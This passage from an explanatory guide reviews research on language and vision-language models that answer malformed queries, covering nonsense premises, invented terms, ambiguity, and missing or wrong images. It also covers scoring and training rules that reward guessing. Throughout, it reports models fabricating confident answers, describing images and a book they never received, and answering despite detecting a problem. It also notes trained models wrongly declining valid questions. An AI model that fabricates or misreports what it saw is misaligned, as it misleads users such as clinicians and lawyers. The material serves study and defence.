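| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
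| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the gap between developers was still new then. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the third quarter of 2025, every developer's models accepted nonsense at least half the time. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Operators should look up current models on his leaderboard, since he adds new ones as they come out.

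Extra reasoning often did not help. The *Methodology Critique* compares 25 pairs of results in which the same model ran with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Most average changes were small on the two-point scale. Anthropic's models gained 0.04 and OpenAI's lost 0.09, though the Chinese developer Moonshot's models lost 0.27. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer rather than to check whether the question has a valid one.

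The critique's main objection is that the grades reflect how bluntly a model rejects a question as well as whether it detects the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote in one answer that "fiduciary intensity" is "not a standard legal term", but then defined it and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the answer a 0, the same grade as an answer that shows no sign of detecting the problem.

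A text search found explicit signs of detection in 194 of the 3,242 answers graded 0, or about 6%. Regrading them as partial challenges would raise OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36, so the objection hardly affects the ranking. The search would miss cases where a model detected the problem without mentioning it, but so would a person reading the answer. A lawyer who receives a scoring framework for a made-up concept is not much safer if the answer first spends half a sentence calling the term non-standard. Even according to the critique, grading what the user sees is defensible.

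The critique also suggests that reasoning lowers scores partly by making answers longer, which can make the pushback harder to notice. But for models other than Claude, reasoning added an average of only 155 characters to answers that typically run to about 4,000. Favoritism among the judges does not explain Anthropic's lead either. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models higher scores than the other two judges did, while the Claude judge gave Claude slightly lower scores.

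A more serious limitation is that every question in the benchmark is nonsense. A model that rejected everything would get a perfect score, and the results cannot measure how often the top models reject valid questions.

### Names for things that do not exist

A question can have a false premise without sounding absurd. Asking when something was introduced presupposes that it exists, and if a model answers with a date, its answer presupposes this too.

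In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 23 models on this kind of question. They took apart real terms and names and recombined the pieces into 62,411 new ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked the models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model abstained in each reply, and failing to abstain counted as an error.

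Six small open models answered the full set of questions. Their average error rate was 16.2% when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all the questions, individual models' error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The other models answered questions about subsets of roughly 1,000 items. The table shows error rates for some of the 23 models on invented technical terms.

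| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

The newest model Jung and Gonen tested was Gemini 3.6 Flash. They did not test Claude or OpenAI's closed models, so their results cannot be compared with BullshitBench's top scores.

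The error rates for questions about meaning probably overstate the problem. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug. Explaining the term as a skin inflammation caused by the drug would be sensible, but the reply would count as an error if it didn't include a hedge. A reply that makes up a date or place can't be defended this way. A few of the "non-existent" items may also be real, since a web search flagged 4.6% of those checked as possibly real, but excluding them did not change the findings.

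Neither size nor specialization reliably helped. Llama 3.3 70B made up meanings for 51% of the terms, about twice the rate of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. SaulLM, a model specialized in law, had a 90% error rate on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general-purpose counterpart. In medicine, one specialized model did much better than its counterpart and another did somewhat worse.

The reasoning models had high error rates on every question except the one about existence. Because they were different models from the others, something besides reasoning may be responsible. GPT-OSS made fewer errors when it reasoned more, at least in the replies it finished. These results and BullshitBench's mixed ones suggest that an operator cannot predict from the reasoning setting alone whether a model will challenge a false premise.

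Some models also avoided errors by abstaining more often in general. Llama 3.1 8B and the two best Qwen models were among the most likely to abstain even when asked about common, real concepts.

Even when a model abstains from answering, its reply can mislead. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found false claims in 11. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a made-up collision involving an airport train in Los Angeles.

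Few operators will ask about an invented concept such as a pericline circuit, but many ask about rare diseases or obscure statutes. Across 64 combinations of model, question and subset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A model that invents a history for a non-existent disease may therefore also invent one for a real disease that rarely appeared in its training data.

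### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Questions that contain nonsense or invented names fall under false premises, which is only one of the six categories in AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025). The examples and replies in this table are illustrations.

| Category | Example | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | When did the Eiffel Tower move to Lyon? | It did not move |
| Unknown answer | Who will win the 2050 World Cup? | Nobody knows yet |
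| Missing context | How long does the drive take at 60 miles an hour? | How far is it? |
| Unclear intent | Who played Annie? | In which version? |
| Subjective question | Is Rome more beautiful than Paris? | That depends on taste |
| Outdated information | Who is the champion now? | My information may be out of date |

A bare "I don't know" would count as abstention in every row, but the remedies differ. Someone who asked about Annie can easily name the film, while someone who asked about the Eiffel Tower has to drop the question and may be relying on the same false belief elsewhere.

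Questions with unclear intent also differ from the others in that a direct answer may be right. If the user meant the 1982 film, naming the actress in that film is correct. The query is still risky because a user who meant another version may not realize that the answer refers to the 1982 film.

### Detecting a problem and answering anyway

A model may answer a malformed query because it failed to detect the problem, or it may answer despite being able to detect it. The operator can easily get a better response from the same model only in the second case, by asking about the problem directly.

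Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the gap between recognizing that a question is ambiguous and showing this in the answer. They used 1,000 questions, and the 575 ambiguous ones had more than four readings each on average. They asked ten models to answer the questions, and another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each response as a request for clarification, a refusal or a direct answer. Separately, they asked the ten models whether each question was ambiguous.

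Most of the models typically recognized 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer, they answered more than 95% of questions in most cases. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The word "knowing" in the title somewhat overstates this result. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and at least four of the ten did so for more than half of the clear questions when given no supporting passages. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones, even if it can barely tell them from the rest. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, recognizing only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions but about 90% of the clear ones. The prompt in the other test also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

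Su and Cardie then supplied Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but made the models ask clarifying questions even less often. The models seemed to treat the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, although passages that supply missing knowledge still can't show which Annie the user meant.

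The ten models were old by 2026 standards, the newest being GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. The results on existence questions show a similar gap in newer models. When asked whether an invented term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash was wrong 6% of the time, but it made up a meaning for 42% of the terms.

Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards answers people find helpful. If so, developers can narrow it by changing the rewards, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* did for problems beyond a model's ability.

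### A signal that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a team led from RMIT University in Australia (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap inside ten open models. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The team used three sets of questions, in which the unanswerable ones either had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or lacked a document needed for one step of the reasoning.

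Just before a model writes the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply, it gives every possible token a score. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence". The researchers subtracted the highest score among those tokens from the highest score among all the others:

margin = best score for a token that begins an answer − best score for a token that begins an abstention

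A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model did next 97.6% of the time.

AUROC measures how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The average was 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the model and the questions. Although the models generally leaned less toward answering unanswerable questions than answerable ones, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, meaning the models still leaned toward answering them. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

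This type of model processes text in a series of layers, and each component in a layer contributes to the final scores. To find the components that mattered, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also added pressure to open all the gates, and in another, pressure to close them. They labeled components abstention-promoting if their gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open, and commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close. In the median model, the two groups together made up only 5.2% of the components.

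The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. Between 60% and 70% of the way through the layers, the running count of commitment-promoting components was more than twice that of abstention-promoting ones in every model, and the two counts evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a tendency to answer, which the later corrections are often too weak to reverse.

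They tested this by changing the components' strength. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The decrease in one error nearly equaled the increase in the other, a tradeoff like the one a witness makes by adopting a stricter criterion. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect.

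Removing components gave a less tidy result. Without the abstention-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components had the same effect, more strongly, and lowered the average AUROC by 0.17. Those components evidently push models toward an answer and also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, so describing the two sets as an accelerator and a weak brake is too simple.

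The models also contained information that their replies did not use. The researchers trained a small classifier on the components' separate contributions, before the model added them together. It correctly decided whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and declined 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. On two sets of questions not used in its training, it still beat the margin for every model, by about 7 percentage points on average.

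This supports the idea that a model can detect an invalid question and still answer it. However, the classifier learned from labeled examples, and the model may not be able to report the information that the classifier extracts. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which a company running an open model has but a user of a commercial chatbot does not. The largest models tested had 27 and 35 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the pattern holds in the leading commercial models.

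### Asking first

An operator without access to a model's internals can ask the model whether a query has an answer before asking for that answer. For an unfamiliar name, the operator can first ask whether the thing exists and continue only if the answer is yes. At the rates in the table, about 6% of invented terms would pass this check with Gemini 3.6 Flash, whereas the model made up a meaning for 42% of them when asked directly what they meant.

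Jung and Gonen asked the two questions separately and did not test them as a procedure, so the benefit is an inference. The benefit also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted 14% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed but supplied a date for only 1%, so for that model the existence check would be less reliable than asking for the date directly.

Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous works less well because of false alarms. Suppose a model flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 50% of clear ones, and one question in five is ambiguous. Only 26% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. An operator could instead ask the model to list the possible readings. The operator knows which reading they meant, so they can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, and the list would show any real ambiguity. None of these studies tested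 that variation either.

The check is least supported for questions like the one about invoice fonts, where everything named is real and only the connection is nonsense. A model asked whether fonts can affect earnings might come up with a mechanism, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it reasoned about the legal question.

Wording and timing probably matter too. "Does this term exist?" hints less at the expected answer than "This term exists, doesn't it?", and a fresh session keeps the model's earlier answer from influencing its new one. Su and Cardie's results suggest asking the model whether a query is ambiguous before adding retrieved passages, since the passages made clarifying questions less likely.

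A web search can check a name without relying on the model's memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often declined to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They warn that this may work less well for rare terms, which return a few pages, and in languages other than English. Hospitals and security agencies may not be able to send their queries to a search engine.

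An operator can also measure the problem in their own field by asking the model about invented terms. A medical team could recombine parts of real disease names, confirm that the results do not exist, and mix them with real but rare diseases in its usual prompts. Any history or treatment the model gives for an invented disease is an error. If the model avoids these errors, its answers about the real diseases show whether it is simply declining to discuss anything unfamiliar.

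## Models asked about an image or document they never received

A sensible question about a chest X-ray has no right answer if the X-ray never reached the model, which can happen when an upload fails or a program drops the attachment. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could reply that it sees no image, but it often describes one instead.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) named this failure. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes nonexistent visual input without any sign of uncertainty, and distinguishes it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive.

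### How often models describe a missing image

The team wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to license plates. They sent the questions without any images to 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. GPT-5 then classified each reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

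Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. In ordinary chat apps, models noticed the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. An automated system may well add such a line, and nobody may be watching when its upload fails.

The replies were specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, 98 people in a crowd and an acute stroke on a brain scan.

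Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with prompts that falsely stated an image was attached. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies that named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, outnumbered them overall. The results show which diagnoses the model makes up when misled, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive a false diagnosis.

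OpenAI measured the same failure before it had a name, by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older model o3 answered as if it had the chart 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives rates of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2 when prompts had strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format over reporting that the image was missing. With looser formats, GPT-5.2's rate was 54%, compared with GPT-5.1's 34%, so the format explains only part of the increase. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra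 as asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but that description does not give a missing-image rate.

### Passing image tests without images

Models can also answer many questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of image and video questions, with and without the visual input, and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without it. The table shows two of the benchmarks, both of which use questions with five answer options. The figures without images are calculated from the published counts.

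| Model | Medical questions, no images | Medical questions, with images | Microscopy questions, no images | Microscopy questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 32% | 69% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Part of the accuracy that models keep without images is luck. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. A model that got 80% right with images and guessed without them would keep 63% of its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three with images, kept only about half of its accuracy on the two benchmarks in the table, so it was using the images. But all three models did much better than chance without images.

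The wording of a question about an image can contain strong clues to the answer. The team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without any of the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the result is better evidence of patterns in the benchmark than of skill in radiology. An operator who chooses a model for its score on such a test may be choosing the one that is best at guessing from the question.

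According to Asadi and colleagues, the descriptions and reasoning that models invent read just like those based on real images. This is their own judgment, and they don't report testing whether readers could tell the two apart. Their examples still show why the text is of little help. GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray has the usual headings and mentions clear lungs and a normal-sized heart, which would be true of many real X-rays. Someone who reads only the report has no image to check those statements against.

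### Blank images and wrong ones

Sometimes the model receives a useless image, such as a black rectangle from a faulty transfer or another patient's X-ray from a filing mistake. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each of 1,000 test questions with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. They tested models before and after training them to decline when the image did not support the question.

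The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The figures after training are averages over four training runs.

| Input and error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image of a different kind: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: model wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

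Before training, the model made the most errors on black images. Training nearly eliminated those errors but removed only about a third of the errors on wrong images of the same kind. After training, wrong images of the same kind had the highest mirage rate in all 15 runs, which covered ten models.

The rates are rough. Another AI model judged the replies, and when people checked a sample, they confirmed only about 60% of the mirages it had flagged, so the true rates are probably lower. But the judge did not count a reply as a mirage if it described what the wrong image showed, even though an accurate description of another patient's lungs could do as much harm as an invented one.

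People found these cases hard too. The two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 replies to black images.

A wrong image of the right kind has the general features that the question implies. Sometimes nothing in the image or the question could reveal the mistake. For example, "Is there fluid around the lungs?" has a true answer for any chest X-ray, including the wrong patient's. Ahmed and colleagues audited 3,000 image-question pairs from their training data and found only two with an undetectable mismatch, so in their experiment a careful look at the image could usually have exposed the mistake.

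When the image alone can't show that it is the wrong one, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A patient number or scan date could show that an X-ray is the wrong one, much as the transaction time could have shown that the video was the wrong one in the Miami check case.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a loss only slightly higher than the best possible model that uses them if the questions give away most of the answers:

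loss without images − loss with images = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If it is close to zero, training barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model does not learn how to respond to them. The proof concerns ideal models and does not show how much of any real model's behavior has this cause.

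Their remedy trains the model in two stages. The first trains the part that connects images to language, so that it can distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones. The second shows the model each training question four times, once with each of the four kinds of image used in the test, and teaches it to answer only when it has the right one. Across the 15 runs, the share of unsuitable images that produced mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

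The choice of training examples mattered. In separate experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used only the second stage, training on right images alone raised the overall mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding black images eliminated mirages on those images but left the rate at 92% for wrong images of the same kind. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable text questions left the overall rate at 77%. Training on all four kinds of image brought the overall rate down to 6%. A model that detects missing images may therefore still fail to detect wrong ones.

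Training also makes the models decline questions they should answer. In the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random starting points, the model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with the right image. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44% of such questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

### Checking the image before the model answers

A separate program can check whether the image fits the question, even if the operator uses a commercial model that they cannot retrain. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built one from CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match text. Their program measures how closely the image matches the question and whether the match grows stronger in the network's later layers. If the combined score is too low, the system declines to answer.

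They tested the check with 14 vision-language models on 19,004 image-question pairs. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest were split evenly among black images, wrong images of the same kind and images of a different kind. The models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0% without the check, and the rate was 7.5% with it.

These rates are shares of all inputs, including the valid ones. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so a model that answered everything would score 75%, and a score of 7.5% means the model answered one in ten of the invalid inputs.

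The published accuracy figures also imply that the check blocks many valid inputs. Out of every 100 inputs, 25 were valid. The check classified 16.5 of the 100 wrongly. Of these, 7.5 were invalid inputs that it let through, and nearly all of the other 9 must have been valid inputs that it blocked. The table applies the same calculation to other methods, including a prompt that tells the model to judge whether the image fits the question before answering.

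| Method | Invalid inputs answered | Valid inputs blocked, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no check | 97% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no check | 76% | – |
| GPT-5.4 judges the image first | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 judges the image first | 15% | 3% |
| Separate check alone | 10% | 36% |
| Separate check combined with Claude's judgment | 8% | 22% |

For these two models, the prompt alone produced most of the reduction and blocked very few valid questions. It had no effect on the weakest model, BLIP2, which still answered everything. The rates with no check are probably inflated, because the prompt used there told the models to answer directly and without explanation, which left little room to object.

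Most uploads succeed, so the number of valid inputs a check blocks matters more in practice than in this test. Suppose 2 inputs in 100 are invalid, with the same mix of problems as in the test. The separate check would stop about 1.8 of them and as many as 35 valid ones. An operator who got that many false alarms would soon override the check. Claude's own judgment would stop about 1.7 invalid inputs and at most 3 valid ones.

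A simple measure of how much brightness varies across a picture caught every black image in the test and wrongly flagged only 120 of about 14,250 real ones. Software can catch a missing attachment even more simply, by checking that the file exists before sending the question.

Wrong images of the same kind were again the hardest to detect. In seven of the ten subject areas, the check separated them from right images fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.95. On one set of chest X-ray questions, where mixing up two patients' images could do serious harm, the AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

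### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model that has an image may still answer from the question alone, and its reply won't show this. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to detect such replies from the internal activity of two open models. They labeled a reply a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed. If the model instead said it needed the image, they labeled the original reply genuine.

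They then kept the image the same, reworded questions slightly, and looked for pairs in which one wording produced a mirage and the other did not. This kept simple classifiers, called probes, from succeeding just by recognizing the topic. Probes trained on these pairs identified mirages 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the model they read.

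Probes that used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one test. But the labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image, which accounts for some of that success. An operator who has run the model both ways can compare the answers without a probe.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other it answers from patterns in the text. If so, removing giveaway questions from training data would help only with the second kind. They present this as a hypothesis because their results are correlations and they did not test the effect of changing the models' activity. Ahmed and colleagues tried the probe as a detector, which left a mirage rate of 13%, compared with 6% for a model trained to decline.

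### A book the model could not open

Missing documents cause the same problem. In 2026, a reader asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol what it made of a 1977 biography's description of the cricketing abilities of T. C. Fry, an English headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and the reader could find no digital version.

At its highest reasoning setting, the model called the author's assessment "slightly generous" and attributed the supposed exaggeration to the author's admiration for Fry. It also cited a school register found online that listed Fry in the cricket team. The reader, who had the book, reported that almost everything the model wrote about the author's description was wrong. The model did not reveal at any reasoning setting that it had not seen the text.

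Asking the model to show humility and avoid unsupported claims helped little. At one setting it admitted that it could not access the book, but at the others it only called its conclusions cautious or tentative. The test put one question to one family of models, so we can't infer an error rate from it. But it shows that a web search can make a mirage more convincing, because the facts about Fry's cricket were real and only the account of the book was invented.

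### Running the question without the input

An operator can check for mirages by asking the same question in a fresh session without the image or document, then comparing the answers. The wording should stay the same, because a model told that the input is missing may not repeat an answer it could have given without seeing the input. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it got fewer questions right than when they left the image out without comment.

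Asadi and colleagues recommend this comparison. They report that in a companion study of heart images, an automated version combined with reworded questions and checks between different types of data cut the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

If the model gives the same answer with and without the input, it can produce that answer from the question alone, so the answer is weak evidence of what the input contains. A match does not show that the answer is wrong, or that the model ignored the input when it had it. GPT-5 described an X-ray it never received as normal, which is also the right answer for many real X-rays. Matches on yes-or-no questions will often be coincidences.

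Repeating the control makes it more informative. If a model reports "normal" in 18 of 20 runs without an X-ray, another "normal" with the X-ray attached is little evidence that the image affected the answer. If it never reports a broken rib in those 20 runs but reports one every time the X-ray is attached, the image probably caused the answer.

An answer that changes when an image is added doesn't prove that the model read the right image. Ben-Levi and colleagues treated such cases as ambiguous because adding an image can change one mirage into another. The wrong patient's X-ray would also change the answer. To test whether a model's answers depend on what the image shows, an operator can attach another image of the same kind whose contents are known to differ. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model is not reading the image properly.

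None of these comparisons will reveal that the operator attached the wrong file. To catch that mistake, the operator can ask the model for a detail that appears only in the right file, such as the patient number printed on a scan, and compare the reply with the original record. This works only if the detail isn't in the prompt or the file name. The reader with the Fry biography could have asked for the first sentence of the chapter and checked it against the page.

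## Scoring and training language models to abstain

Training can teach a model to decline an unsuitable image, but most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing and so helps keep made-up answers common.

### Why guessing pays

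Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance is above zero, so a model that maximizes its score never abstains. Students also guess on exams that don't deduct points for mistakes.

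Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Accuracy scores can favor the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

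*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, tests a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
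|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of current models' fabrication it explains.

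### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams have long deducted points for mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points, a model with a chance *p* of being right can expect

score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold *t*, the tester sets the cost of a wrong answer at

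*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. If it is 80% likely to be right, it should answer, because it would score 0.2 on average.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 95% likely to be right |
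|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −39.0 | −4.0 |

A tester can get the same effect without deductions by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

No answer to a malformed query is right, so any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice if the model recognizes the problem. If it can't tell which queries are malformed, it should lower its estimated chance of being right on every query. Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right on sound questions, but one question in ten is malformed. Its overall chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which is below the 75% threshold. Answering would raise its expected score on a test made up entirely of sound questions but lower it in actual use.

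### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, along with the question, much as police tell a witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Both instructions make it acceptable not to choose, but the warning concerns the chance that no right answer is available, while the penalty concerns how much a mistake matters. In signal detection terms, either one should raise the criterion for answering without improving the witness's memory or the model's knowledge. An operator could put both the penalty and a warning that the question may have no right answer in a prompt, though none of these studies tested the combination.

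Stating the penalty for wrong answers had some effect on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

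Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less effect. They gave 11 leading models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 10% wrong with a 100-point penalty scores about −9 points per question on average. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain why their results differ.

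### Objections to penalty scoring

The rule works only if the model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident in a wrong answer will still give it when the threshold is 75%. The negative scores on SimpleQA suggest that the four models were too ready to answer, and the next section covers how well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Malformed queries make this problem worse, because a model that accepts a false premise may be very confident in what follows from it. A penalty can discourage such answers only if the test includes malformed queries.

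In practice, the operator or developer also has to set a default *t*, because users rarely state a threshold in real prompts, as Kalai and colleagues concede. If a tester doesn't disclose the penalty for a mistake, the model has to guess how much the mistake matters.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out a great deal. A drug dose wrong by a factor of ten is worse than one 5% too high, but both lose the same number of points. A clarifying question fits none of the three categories well. Some answers are right for a meaning the user did not intend, such as advice on cellphones for someone asking about a landline. Kalai and colleagues say their framework does not cover such answers.

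Better models and web search will reduce the number of questions that call for abstention, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. When a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

### Rewarding abstention during training

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem repeatedly and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, changes only the scoring, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer.

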